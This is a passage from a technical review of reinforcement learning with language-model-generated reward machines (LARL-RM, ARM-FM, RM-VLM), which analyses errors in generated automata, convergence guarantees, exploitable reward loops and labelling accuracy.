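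Lidayan and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result for ordinary reinforcement learning. If a potential depends on everything the agent has experienced, stays bounded and only rises during training, the agent's policy eventually comes as close to optimal as desired. A potential from a revised machine often violates the last condition, because correcting a false sign of progress usually lowers the potential of some state.

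## Language-model automata used as advice: LARL-RM

An automaton that may be wrong can help an agent by narrowing the search for the reward machine, without supplying any reward or potential. JIRP starts that search with no knowledge of the task, so its early machines are often wrong. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvisoRL, an extension of JIRP in which a user gives advice as one or more automata, which may be incomplete or wrong. LARL-RM later replaced the user with a language model.

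### What the advice means

An advice automaton has no reward values. It only accepts or rejects label sequences. If it accepts a sequence, the last step may earn a positive reward, and if it rejects the sequence, the last step must not. Neider and colleagues call an advice automaton D compatible with the true reward machine if, for every label sequence l₁…lₖ with rewards r₁…rₖ,

rₖ > 0 implies that D accepts l₁…lₖ.

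Compatible advice must accept every sequence that earns the reward, but it may also accept sequences that don't. In the delivery task, "coffee at some point" is compatible because no agent earns the reward without coffee, even though the advice also accepts sequences in which the agent breaks the decoration. An automaton that accepts every sequence is compatible with every task but gives no guidance.

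Advice is therefore incompatible exactly when it is over-restrictive:

| Error in the advice automaton | Compatible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing progress transition | No | It rejects every delivery |
| Reversed order | No | It rejects coffee followed by office |
| Needless order (either-order variant) | No | It rejects successes in the other order |
| Missing failure transition | Yes | It accepts every real delivery, along with some failures |
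| Spurious acceptance | Yes | It accepts every real delivery, along with some failures |

The last two errors ruined the task when the faulty machine supplied the whole reward, but they don't when it is used as advice, because the environment still determines which of the accepted sequences receive a reward.

### How the advice enters the search

Like JIRP, AdvisoRL stores each counterexample and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces all the stored rewards. The advice adds one constraint. When the candidate machine and the advice automaton read the same sequence of labels, the candidate must not output a positive reward on any label that takes the automaton to a non-accepting state.

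In the delivery task, JIRP's first counterexample was coffee followed by office, with rewards 0 and 1. The smallest machine that fits it has one state and gives a reward of 1 for any arrival at the office. The advice "coffee at some point" rules out that machine, because it would reward an agent that went to the office without coffee. The solver therefore has to use a second state from the start, so the agent never trains with a machine that makes this error.

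If a trace earns a positive reward on a sequence that the advice rejects, AdvisoRL drops that advice automaton and infers a new machine without it. The trace is always a counterexample to the current machine too, because the machine had to predict no positive reward for that sequence.

Neider and colleagues tested the method in an office grid where the agent has to visit location b, then d, then b again and finally g. They ran 30 simulations for each set of advice:

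| Advice | Median training steps | Median time spent on inference | Average number of inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| b, then d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Even naming the first location cut training by about a third and inference time by more than 90%. Naming only the last one, g, was also compatible advice and reduced training steps, but it increased inference time. Neider and colleagues suggest that giving a final goal without intermediate steps may be counterproductive, since the algorithm then collected many more traces.

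The LARL-RM paper also tests incorrect advice and reports that the algorithm quickly eliminated it and converged to an optimal policy. The paper gives no figures for this test and doesn't describe the errors in the advice.

### Advice that supplies missing memory

In a second experiment, advice solved a problem that the environment reward could not reveal. A taxi has to pick up a passenger at location A and take them to B, but the agent can't see whether the passenger is on board. One label appears only when the passenger is at B. Without advice, the algorithm infers a two-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for this label. The machine predicts every reward correctly, so no counterexample arises, but it doesn't record the pickup, so the agent never reaches the optimal reward. The same problem occurred in the cookie building.

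The advice "A is empty at some point" was enough to fix this. The passenger starts at A, so A is empty only after the pickup, and the inferred machine gains a state that records it. Of the six sets of advice tested, only this one and the complete sequence of events led to the optimal reward.

The fix depends on the solver also checking label sequences that can't occur, such as the passenger appearing at B without having left A. The two-state machine would reward that sequence, which the advice forbids. If the solver checked compatibility with the advice only on possible sequences, it could return the useless two-state machine again.

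### From a prompt to an automaton

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, introduced LARL-RM. Their example is a car that has to turn right at an intersection. The program builds the advice automaton in stages:

1. It tells the language model to act as an expert in American traffic rules and explain a right turn step by step. The answer starts with getting into the right lane, signalling, and checking for traffic and pedestrians.
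2. It asks the model to match each step to a given list of events and actions. The events here include a green light, a car and a pedestrian.
3. It asks for the states and transitions that the matched steps require.
4. It creates a new automaton state for each instruction and makes the last one accepting.

For more complicated tasks, the prompt instead contains example automata with short descriptions, and an instruction for the model to reason step by step before writing its own automaton. The examples may come from unrelated tasks.

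Errors can enter at several of these stages. The car has no event for using its turn signal, so the model has to omit that step or match it to something else. The last stage turns a numbered list into a chain of states, so it is likely to impose needless ordering. That ordering makes the advice incompatible, so a reward can reveal it.

### When the program asks again

LARL-RM uses the automaton in the same way as AdvisoRL. After each counterexample, it looks through the stored traces for a positive reward on a sequence that the automaton rejects. If it finds one, it adds that sequence to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton. It then infers a new reward machine and resets the Q-values. (AdvisoRL can transfer some of them, as JIRP does.)

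The new automaton isn't guaranteed to accept the sequence from the prompt. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues write only that it has a chance of being compatible. They therefore limit the number of queries, and once the limit is reached, the program continues without advice. Their pseudocode omits the step that discards a contradicted automaton, but their text describes it and their proof relies on it. Without that step, the solver could search for a machine that both gives and withholds a reward for the same sequence.

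The program never requests a correction to an over-permissive automaton. If the language model omits the decoration, the reward machine learned from failed deliveries will account for it, but the advice will not change. An advice automaton that remains in use after training may therefore describe the task incorrectly.

### Why the guarantee survives wrong advice

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues treat the language model as an adversary that may give the worst possible answer every time. They prove that LARL-RM still almost surely converges to an optimal policy if every episode lasts at least

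max{2|M| · (|A| + 1) · n_max, |M| · (|A| + 1)²}

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states, |A| the number of states in the true machine and n_max the number of states in the largest advice automaton. The bound comes from Neider and colleagues, who prove the same result for AdvisoRL.

The proof relies on the finite query budget, which limits the language model to supplying finitely many automata. For each incompatible automaton, some fairly short sequence shows the incompatibility. This follows from the argument Shehab and colleagues use for their depth bound, applied to combinations of the agent's position, the true machine's state and the advice automaton's state. Exploration eventually produces such a sequence, and the program drops the automaton. Once all the incompatible automata are gone, the true machine satisfies every constraint and the argument for JIRP applies.

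The bound is 312 steps for the delivery building, which has 13 positions, when the true machine and the advice have three states each. The formula of Xu and colleagues gave 65,535 for the same building. Their proof had to account for every set of positions where the agent might be, while this one tracks a single position at a time. The improvement has little to do with the advice, because the bound would be 208 without it.

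JIRP's other conditions still apply. Most importantly, the environment has to supply its own reward, and that reward has to take priority over the advice. When advice contradicts a trace, the program drops the advice and keeps the trace.

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) reverses this priority for ordinary automata. Its algorithm treats the advice as correct and consults the oracle, which gives correct answers, only for questions the advice can't answer. Wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target.

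Other methods check generated automata without using rewards. In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Neary and Topcu (2025) refine the automata against formal specifications, which raised the probability of satisfying those specifications by 40 percent. This can catch only errors that the specifications cover. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues have a second language model criticise each draft, but they don't use counterexamples from training to correct the machine afterwards.

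### What wrong advice costs

Wrong advice does little harm if the agent's first success contradicts it. Suppose the language model reverses the order of the delivery, so that its automaton accepts only after an office visit followed by coffee. Suppose also that the first reward machine has one state and always outputs 0, which is compatible with any advice. The advice then has no influence until the agent earns a reward. If the agent gets the coffee and takes it to the office without having been there before, the automaton rejects the trace, and the mistake adds one query and one automaton.

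But the agent may have passed through the office before it found the coffee. Its trace is then office, coffee, office, with rewards 0, 0 and 1. The backwards automaton accepts this trace, so LARL-RM keeps the advice. If the agent moves entirely at random and episodes have no time limit, about 44% of first deliveries in the building are of this kind.

Without the advice, the solver could infer a two-state machine that only tracks the coffee, which would fit the trace and could let the agent learn the direct route. The smallest machine that also fits the advice has three states and predicts a reward only if the agent went to the office before getting the coffee. An agent trained with this machine learns the 15-step detour, for a return of 0.229 instead of 0.387.

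To expose the error, the agent has to deliver coffee without visiting the office first. Its policy at the start leads to the office, so it needs four exploratory steps in a row to reach the coffee machine instead. If it explores 10% of the time and then chooses each exit with equal probability, the chance of this is about 1 in 240,000 per episode. (From the coffee machine its policy takes it to the office anyway, assuming it has learned to avoid the decoration.)

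The deliveries at the end of the detour don't correct the mistake either, because the agent is in a later machine state by then. It still updates the initial state's Q-values with the hypothesis's reward, which is 0 for arriving at the office with coffee.

So an error in the advice can make the agent less likely to produce the trace that would expose it, but cannot rule that trace out. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed exploration rate almost surely produces every possible trajectory that fits into an episode. But an agent that stops exploring or runs out of training time may keep the wrong advice and the slower route.

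### Experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested LARL-RM on two small driving tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging five runs for each. In the first, the car has to go to intersection J and then turn right towards intersection b, while watching for the traffic light, other cars and pedestrians. The language model's advice was that the car has to be at J with a green light and no car or pedestrian in the way. Agents with this advice converged sooner than agents without any.

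In the second task, the car may take any route to b. The language model first wrote an automaton that required the car to pass through J. A counterexample contradicted it, and the revised automaton required only that the car reach b with a green light and a clear road. The agents with advice again converged sooner than those without it, even though the first automaton was wrong. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 30%.

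The LARL-RM paper uses "compatible" loosely here. It also describes a version that requires a green light and a clear road at J, and then at b, as equivalent to the true machine. Under the paper's own definition, that version is incompatible if the car can earn the reward by a route that avoids J.

An appendix compares LARL-RM with a version that never queries the language model for a new automaton. With compatible advice, both learned faster than an agent without advice. With incompatible advice on the first task, the version without new queries could take longer than learning without advice, while updating the prompt, as LARL-RM does, made a speed-up more likely. The text doesn't quantify the delay.

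These tests provide some evidence that asking again helps, but they cover only a narrow range of errors. The one wrong automaton that Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues spell out adds an unnecessary stop, and an agent that can reach b another way will easily expose the error. They didn't report testing reversed steps, or wrong advice that is consistent with the agent's first success. They also didn't compare the language model with a person writing the same short automata, so the 30% measures the value of advice more than the value of generating it with a language model.

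GPT-3.5-Turbo is also several generations old by 2026. The convergence theorem holds however bad the model's answers are, but the speed-up depends on the model. A current model would probably write fewer incompatible automata for these two tasks, but both are too short to show much about how often any model would get a longer task right.

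## Language-model machines added to the task reward: ARM-FM

ARM-FM (Creus Castanyer et al., released in October 2025 and published at ICLR 2026) adds the output of the language model's automaton to the environment reward at every step and keeps the automaton fixed throughout training. This gives the automaton more influence than in LARL-RM, where a reward from the environment can override it.

### From a task description to a reward

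ARM-FM starts with a description of the task in ordinary language and a picture of the environment. From these, a language model writes

- an automaton with states, transitions and rewards;
- a Python function for each event, which returns true or false and together with the others forms the labelling function;
- a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

A second model, the critic, reviews the draft, and the first model revises it. The two repeat this for a set number of rounds. A person can optionally approve the result or ask for corrections.

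The agent's policy receives an embedding of the machine state's instruction, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, rather than the state's number. Instructions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so an agent that has learned to fetch a red key can use some of that learning to fetch a blue one. But the embeddings are another source of error, because the agent can't distinguish two machine states that the language model describes in the same words, even if the automaton is right.

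The Python functions read the simulator's own data, including the whole grid and the object the agent is carrying. This data has no sensor noise, so a wrong label is a programming error.

### A machine for two locked doors

In UnlockToUnlock, a gridworld task, the agent needs a key to open a first door. Behind it is the key to a second door, which leads to the goal room. Creus Castanyer and colleagues print the machine that GPT-4o generated:

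| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | The agent has the yellow key | u₁ | 0.1 |
| u₁ | The yellow door is open | u₂ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | The agent doesn't have the yellow key | u₀ | −0.1 |
| u₂ | The agent has the red key | u₃ | 0.1 |
| u₃ | The red door is open | u₄ | 0.2 |
| u₃ | The agent doesn't have the red key | u₂ | −0.1 |
| u₄ | The agent is in the goal room | u₅ | 0.3 |
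| u₄ | The agent has the ball | u₅ | 1 |

All other events do not change the machine's state. An agent that makes no mistakes collects 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.9 in total, on top of the environment reward.

The last row hardly ever applies. The agent normally has to enter the goal room before it can reach the ball, and by then the machine is in its final state. If picking up the ball is the real task, reaching the final state this early is spurious acceptance. It does little harm here because the environment still rewards the real success, and the published training loop doesn't end the episode when the machine reaches a final state. If the episode did end there, the agent would collect its 0.3 reward and never get the ball.

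### Three errors in the same machine

The errors and distances below are hypothetical, and the results are calculations, not the paper's findings. Suppose the agent can get the yellow key on step 10, open the yellow door on step 20, get the red key on step 30, open the red door on step 40, enter the goal room on step 42 and pick up the ball on step 50. The environment gives a reward of 1 for picking up the ball and ends the episode. With the paper's gridworld discount factor of 0.99, the true return is 0.611 and the summed return under the published machine is 1.276.

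The first error is a missing transition for opening the yellow door. Without it, the machine stays in u₁, where the agent is still supposed to hold the yellow key. The agent can carry only one object, so it has to drop the yellow key to pick up the red one, and the machine deducts 0.1. Finishing the task is still best, at 0.627, compared with 0.091 for fetching the yellow key and holding on to it. But the optimal policy is much harder to find, because an agent that has never reached the ball only gets a penalty for putting down the key.

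Now suppose the language model reverses the order, so that the machine waits for the red key and door first and the yellow ones afterwards. The agent still has to use the yellow key first, because the red key is behind the yellow door, but it earns no machine reward for that. After it opens the red door, it can go straight to the ball for a total of 0.821. Or it can walk 10 steps back to where it dropped the yellow key, pick it up, and return. The yellow door is already open, so the machine rewards the key and the door on consecutive steps, and then the goal room. The agent picks up the ball on step 70, and the whole route is worth 1.054. The summed reward therefore favours going back for a key that the agent no longer needs, which lowers its true return from 0.611 to 0.500. (It could shorten the detour by leaving the yellow key closer to the red door.)

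Finally, if the machine has no penalty for losing the yellow key, the agent can pick up the key and drop it every two steps, earning 0.1 each time. With no time limit, this is worth 4.59, far more than finishing the task. As in the delivery task, a much smaller repeatable bonus would still be worth more than finishing, in this case anything above about 0.026.

### The optimality argument

The main text of the paper says that "well-designed" machines preserve the optimal policy of the original task. An appendix gives the argument as a proposition with two assumptions:

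1. The machine has no positive reward cycles. For any path that starts and ends in the same machine state, the rewards along the way add up to 0 or less.
2. The reward for entering an accepting state is strictly greater than the cumulative reward of any trajectory that hasn't reached one.

According to the proposition, a policy that is optimal for the machine's reward on product states is also optimal for the original task. The proposition concerns an agent that receives only the machine reward, whereas ARM-FM trains on the sum of the machine reward and the task reward.

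Neither assumption requires the machine to describe the right task. Suppose we change the UnlockToUnlock machine so that it accepts only when the agent has the ball, with a reward of 1. The earlier rewards add up to at most 0.6, and losing a key cancels the reward for getting it, so both assumptions hold. They still hold if we then remove the transition for the yellow door, but the best policy under the machine reward becomes fetching the yellow key and keeping it, which gives a true return of 0. They also hold for the reversed machine, which still sends the agent back for the yellow key. Of the three errors, only the repeatable bonus violates an assumption.

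The proposition therefore needs a further assumption, that the machine accepts exactly those episodes in which the agent succeeds. Even this isn't enough when the agent discounts rewards. DoorKey, another of the gridworld tasks, has a simpler machine that gives 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for the goal. Suppose there were two keys:

| Route | Key | Door | Goal | Summed return |
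|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key | Step 5 | Step 20 | Step 30 | 1.934 |
| Second key | Step 16 | Step 19 | Step 29 | 1.932 |

The route with the second key is one step quicker, so it is better for the true task, but the agent prefers the other route because it gets the 0.2 reward earlier there. The machine reward alone also favors the slower route. The loss here is tiny, and the machine is correct and satisfies both assumptions.

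ARM-FM describes the intermediate rewards in its proof sketch as acting like potential-based shaping. These rewards do cancel when the agent loses a key and picks it up again, but they leave out the discount factor, and the final potential isn't 0. Shaping the environment reward with a proper potential would have been safer, because it preserves the optimal policy even when the machine is wrong.

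### Whether the published machines meet the assumptions

Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the proposition holds for the machines in their paper. Adding up the printed rewards gives a different answer for four of the six:

| Machine | Highest total before the end | Final reward | Positive cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0.6 | 0.3 for the room, 1 for the ball | No |
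| KeyCorridor | 0.55 | 0.5 | No |
| Craftium | 1.5 | 1.25 | No |
| Meta-World | Unlimited | 1.5 | Yes, 0.2 per round |

The violation is probably harmless in UnlockToUnlock, KeyCorridor and Craftium, because the agent can collect each intermediate reward only once and doing so doesn't stop it from collecting the final one. The second assumption would matter if a machine had a side branch with large rewards and no way back to the goal.

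Interpreting the Craftium figures also requires assuming that the printed machine contains mistakes. Its transitions go from wood to stone to iron to diamond, one state at a time, but its reward list attaches all four rewards to the first transition. As printed, the machine gives 0.25 for wood and nothing for the rest. Its list of states also omits the last one. The agents learned the whole sequence, so the training program presumably used the intended rewards.

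The Meta-World machine, which controls a robot arm, has a more serious problem. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 when the gripper grasps it. If the gripper lets go, the machine deducts 0.4 and returns to its initial state, even though the gripper is still near the object, so the next step earns the 0.2 again. An agent that keeps grasping and releasing the object therefore gains 0.2 per round.

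Whether this changes the optimal policy depends on how fast the arm can complete a round. Suppose the environment gives a single reward of 1 for success and there is no time limit. Completing the task is then worth at most 3.9, counting all the machine rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless rounds of three steps each are worth about 6.9, so the agent does best by never placing the object. If a round takes ten steps, the loop is worth only about 2.3, and an agent that can place the object quickly does better by placing it. In the experiments, agents with this machine had higher success rates than agents with only the sparse reward on most tasks, so they can't generally have learned to loop instead of finishing the task.

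### Errors in the labelling code

The Python functions can be wrong even when the automaton is right. In the published code for UnlockToUnlock, the function that checks whether the agent has entered the goal room returns true if the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. This is labeled an "example check" in a code comment. On a map with the goal room on the right, the agent could earn the 0.3 by walking away from the room.

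The same program looks for a yellow key and a red key by name. If a new map had a blue key instead of the yellow one, the machine would never leave u₀, just as if a progress transition were missing. The DoorKey code is more robust because it accepts a key of any colour.

In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball out of the way, get a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. The code counts the door as unlocked if any door on the map is unlocked. This works when the map has only one door. On a map with another door that was never locked, the machine would give the agent the 0.2 reward for unlocking a door as soon as it picked up the key, even if the locked door was still locked.

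For KeyCorridor, Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a final goal. The machine accepts when the red door opens. The code contains a working function that checks whether the agent has reached the goal, but no transition uses it. The automaton and the function each look fine when a reviewer reads them separately.

Each function tests whether something is true now, so several events can be true at once. The training algorithm takes only one event per step, so the reward can depend on the order in which the program checks them. For example, an agent holding the ball in the goal room could earn either 0.3 or 1 in state u₄.

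### What the critic looks for

The critic's instructions show which errors Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected. The critic has to check the automaton for missing edge cases, setbacks that carry no penalty, and reward sizes that an agent could exploit. Dropping the yellow key is one such unpenalized setback.

For the code, the critic has to check that

- every event in the automaton has a function with exactly the same name;
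- there are no functions that the automaton doesn't use;
- each function returns true if and only if its event becomes true in the current state;
- the code uses only the parts of the simulator that the prompt lists.

The critic then either approves the draft or lists the changes it wants.

Some of the published code fails this checklist. The unused goal function in KeyCorridor breaks the rule about extra functions, and the Meta-World loop gives a reward that an agent could exploit. The function for losing the yellow key is true whenever the agent doesn't have the key, even before the agent has first picked it up. This last error is harmless because the automaton ignores the event in u₀.

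So neither the critic nor any human reviewer removed every error on the list. The paper treats human review as a drawback of the method, but says it isn't strictly necessary, though it can improve the output. It also suggests formal verification as future work. Verification would suit the Meta-World error, since an ordinary graph algorithm can find a cycle with a positive total reward in any machine of this size. It wouldn't catch a reversed order, which is wrong only in relation to the task.

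### How well the agents learned

GPT-4o generated the machines for all the training experiments described here except those in XLand-MiniGrid, which used machines generated by open models. Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

| Domain | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, several grid sizes | Plain Q-learning with a neural network, the same with a curiosity bonus, and a language model acting directly | Higher reward at every size, on fixed and random maps |
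| UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup, KeyCorridor | The same | Near-perfect reward on all three; the others made no progress |
| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | PPO with only the reward for the diamond | Consistently completed the whole sequence; PPO alone made little progress |
| Meta-World, five robot-arm tasks | The same algorithm with only the sparse reward | Higher success rates on most tasks |

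The differences are large, and an unaided agent almost never finds the reward on these tasks, so three runs are enough to establish that the machines helped, but too few to show how often a machine would misdirect training. The comparison agents had no reward machine, so the results also don't show how much performance the other agents lost because of errors in their machines.

In UnlockToUnlock, the agents first learned to collect the machine reward, and their success rate rose sharply only after they could do so reliably. The machine was leading them towards the true goal, even though it reached its final state too early. With a reversed or incomplete machine, the machine reward could rise in the same way without any successes following. Creus Castanyer and colleagues plotted the machine reward and the task reward separately, which makes such a failure visible.

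On the Shelf-Place task in Meta-World, agents reached a high success rate only after more careful tuning. Combining the machine with an exploration bonus improved results in most of the robot tasks. A faulty machine and a poorly tuned learning algorithm can both lead to low success, so these experiments don't show whether the positive cycle slowed learning.

Another experiment separated the machine's reward from the memory it provides. A single agent trained on 1, 3, 5 or 10 XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once. With only the embeddings of the machine states, its success rate fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. With only the machine rewards, it could learn several tasks but struggled because its input didn't show which step it was on. With both, it still did well on 10 tasks. An agent trained on two tasks could also solve a third without further training, using a new machine made of familiar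 steps. Such an agent never receives the new task's rewards, so it cannot correct a wrong instruction in the new machine.

### A language model as the judge

In a separate experiment, Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested how well open models write reward machines. They asked models of different sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families to write the automaton, labelling code and instructions for each of 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, judged whether the results were correct, scoring the automaton and the code separately.

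Larger models scored higher, and Qwen3-32B was much better than smaller models at getting the whole specification right. Mistral-Small wrote valid automata more often than correct code, which a single score for the whole machine would not have shown. The study didn't include GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure the quality of the machines in the main experiments.

The judge did not generate any of the machines, which removes one source of bias. But it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, and related models may make the same errors about a task. If both wrongly treat a step as unnecessary, the judge will approve an automaton that omits it.

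A judge that reads the automaton and the code can find undefined states, mismatched names, missing steps and many ordering mistakes. It can't determine which policy the machine will produce, because that also depends on distances, the discount factor and the environment reward. In the Meta-World loop, for example, the machine's text is the same whether a round takes three steps or ten, but only the three-step loop is clearly worth more than finishing the task.

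The judge can also be too strict. In a sample task from XLand-MiniGrid, placing a blue pyramid near a purple square creates a red circle, which the agent then has to take to a green goal. A yellow circle can make the task unsolvable. A machine that covers the pyramid and the red circle but ignores the yellow one has no failure transition, so a careful judge might mark it as wrong. The omission would do little harm to an agent trained on the sum of the machine's reward and the task reward, since the machine gives no reward for touching the yellow circle and the environment gives none if the agent fails.

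XLand-MiniGrid would allow a more direct test. Its tasks have formal goals, such as "the agent is holding this object" or "these two objects are next to each other", so the simulator can determine exactly when an agent succeeds. Someone could run each generated machine on a mix of successful and failed episodes and count how often it accepts a failed episode or rejects a successful one, without using another model to interpret the task. Finding exploitable rewards would still require training an agent or computing the best policy.

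The average over 1,000 tasks may also hide a decline on longer ones. *LLM-FSM* (2026), a benchmark in which language models turn written specifications of state machines into hardware designs, found that accuracy falls as the machines become more complex, though fine-tuning and more computation at inference both helped. Hardware designs have no rewards to exploit, but writing a reward machine for a long task similarly requires keeping track of many states and transitions. Agents also most need the intermediate rewards on long tasks.

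## How often generated machines are right: RM-VLM

For RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon compared each generated machine with one written by an expert, which tests correctness more directly than asking another language model to judge it. They also measured how often a vision-language model mislabels images and how much those errors hurt the agent's performance.

### From a sentence to a reward

RM-VLM starts with task descriptions in ordinary language, a description of the environment and images from recorded episodes.

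1. A language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one shared set of propositions.
2. For each task, it writes a small machine for every sub-goal that the agent can achieve independently. A program combines these into one machine.
3. A vision-language model decides in which images each proposition holds.
4. The agent uses these labels to keep a belief over machine states. Its reward at each step is the change in the total machine reward it can expect to have earned so far, given that belief.

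An agent that is certain of its machine state gets the ordinary machine reward. An uncertain agent is rewarded according to changes in its belief. If the machine gives 1 for finishing the task, a rise of 0.3 in the belief that the task is finished adds 0.3 to the reward, and the agent loses this again if the belief falls back. The loss comes later and is not scaled up to offset discounting, so a temporary mistake leaves a small net gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, a belief that wrongly rises by 0.6 and falls back ten steps later leaves a gain of about 0.06.

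The experiments used the open model Gemma-4-31B for both jobs. They covered 12 tasks, four in each of three environments: GeoGrid, a grid with coloured circles and triangles; OGBench-Scene, where a robot arm handles a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube; and MiniWorld-Pickup, a 3D room with balls and boxes to collect.

### 114 machines out of 120

Gemma wrote a machine for each task ten times. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to the expert's, and in the other six it was malformed. When Parac and Ardon supplied the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent. If the runs were independent, 120 successes would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.5%. Ten runs on the same task are also weaker evidence than runs on ten different tasks would be.

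Parac and Ardon call the matching machines trace-equivalent, but their check is narrower than the term suggests. It compares the minimal label sequences that lead to acceptance, up to a length of 15, and ignores reward values. Wrong values are unlikely, since the prompt fixes them at 0 for intermediate steps, 1 for acceptance and −1 for leaving the accepting state. The check also relies on Gemma to translate its own propositions into the expert's. In GeoGrid, for example, Gemma wrote a proposition for each of the six objects, while the expert had used three colours and two shapes. A misunderstanding that affected both Gemma's machine and its translation could go unnoticed.

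Some of the malformed machines were non-deterministic, meaning that two transitions from the same state apply to the same label. For example, if one transition requires picking up something red and another requires picking up a box, picking up a red box triggers both. A program can detect this by comparing the conditions, without knowing the task, and have the machine regenerated. If each attempt failed independently at the observed rate of 5%, two attempts would both fail 0.25% of the time. On the hardest task, where three of the ten runs failed, both would fail 9% of the time.

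A well-formed machine with its steps in the wrong order passes every check of this kind. The error shows up only if someone compares the machine with the task or if an environment reward contradicts it, and RM-VLM uses no environment reward. A malformed machine can also go unnoticed if nobody runs the check. A program that follows the first transition whose condition holds will still run a non-deterministic machine, and the order in which the transitions are listed will determine what the agent learns.

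The task descriptions were short and explicit. For example, "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle" already lists the machine's transitions in order. The prompt supplied much of the rest. For the robot arm, it included the rule that the drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened. For MiniWorld-Pickup, it included an instruction to add a rejecting transition for every wrong pickup when a task has a strict order, which directly addresses the problem of missing failure transitions. The result of 114 out of 120 therefore shows that Gemma can reliably transcribe clear instructions, but it is much weaker evidence of how Gemma handles requirements that a person forgets to mention.

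Splitting tasks into sub-goals also helped a great deal. When Gemma wrote a single machine for the whole task, it succeeded in only 87 of 120 runs, even with the expert's propositions. It failed all 30 runs on three of the robot tasks. In one of these, the agent has to open both a drawer and a window. Each goes from locked to unlocked to open, so two machines with three states each are enough, but a single machine has to cover nine combinations. It also needs transitions back, because the agent can close or lock things again. Gemma wrote correct single machines for a GeoGrid task that also allows several orders, so having several valid orders wasn't enough to cause failure. The difference may be that visits in GeoGrid can't be undone.

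Parac and Ardon trained every policy with expert-written propositions, machines and priors, so their experiments don't measure how errors in generated machines change what an agent learns. With a correct machine and imperfect labels, the agents had success rates from 0.53 to 1.00 and outperformed the methods without reward machines on every task.

### What the vision model gets wrong

In GeoGrid, 99.6% of the vision model's labels were right. For the robot arm, the results depended on the proposition:

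| Proposition | Vision model's accuracy | Accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Window unlocked | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Cube in drawer | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Drawer open | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 58.3% |

The window is fully open in 36% of the images, so a labeller that always answered "no" would be right 64% of the time, which is more often than the vision model.

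Distillation here means training a small neural network on the vision model's labels, because querying the large model at every step takes too much compute. In GeoGrid, the small network was almost perfect and made fewer errors than the labels it had learned from. Presumably the errors in the labels were scattered, so the network couldn't reproduce them. But the errors about the window seem systematic, and the network learned them.

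Parac and Ardon compared several ways of tracking the machine state from these labels. The numbers are success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Labels taken as true | Belief without a prior | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
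| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The full belief uses a prior, which gives the probability of each label in each machine state before the agent sees the vision model's answer. Keeping a belief without this prior was no better than trusting the labels. However, the agents in the first two columns also had machines without the extra states for "unlocked", so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better tracking from the benefit of those states.

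Closing and locking was the only task on which agents did much worse with the full belief than with true labels. Parac and Ardon point out that it is also the only task that requires detecting a closed drawer and window. But label errors don't fully determine the result. With a different learning algorithm and the same labels, agents reached 0.92 on this task, although they did worse on the two cube tasks.

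In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the labels were so accurate that the tracking method made little difference. Parac and Ardon therefore added noise to two GeoGrid tasks by flipping each label with a fixed probability. In the first task, the agent must visit all six objects with the colours in a set order. In the second, it must visit three colours in order and avoid triangles.

| Flip probability | Six objects, labels taken as true | Six objects, full belief | Avoid triangles, labels taken as true | Avoid triangles, full belief |
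|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With five propositions, each with a flip rate of 2%, about one step in ten contains an error. An agent that trusted the labels ended up with a wrong machine state in 46% of the episodes on the first task and 37% on the second.

The belief also depends on the labeller's error rate, which Parac and Ardon estimate from episodes with true labels. At a flip rate of 2% on the six-object task, assuming half or double the true rate hardly changed the result. At 5%, assuming double the true rate reduced success to 0 because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

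### One belief update by hand

Let b(u) be the current belief in machine state u, and suppose the labeller reports the label L̃, which may be wrong. The new belief in state u' is proportional to

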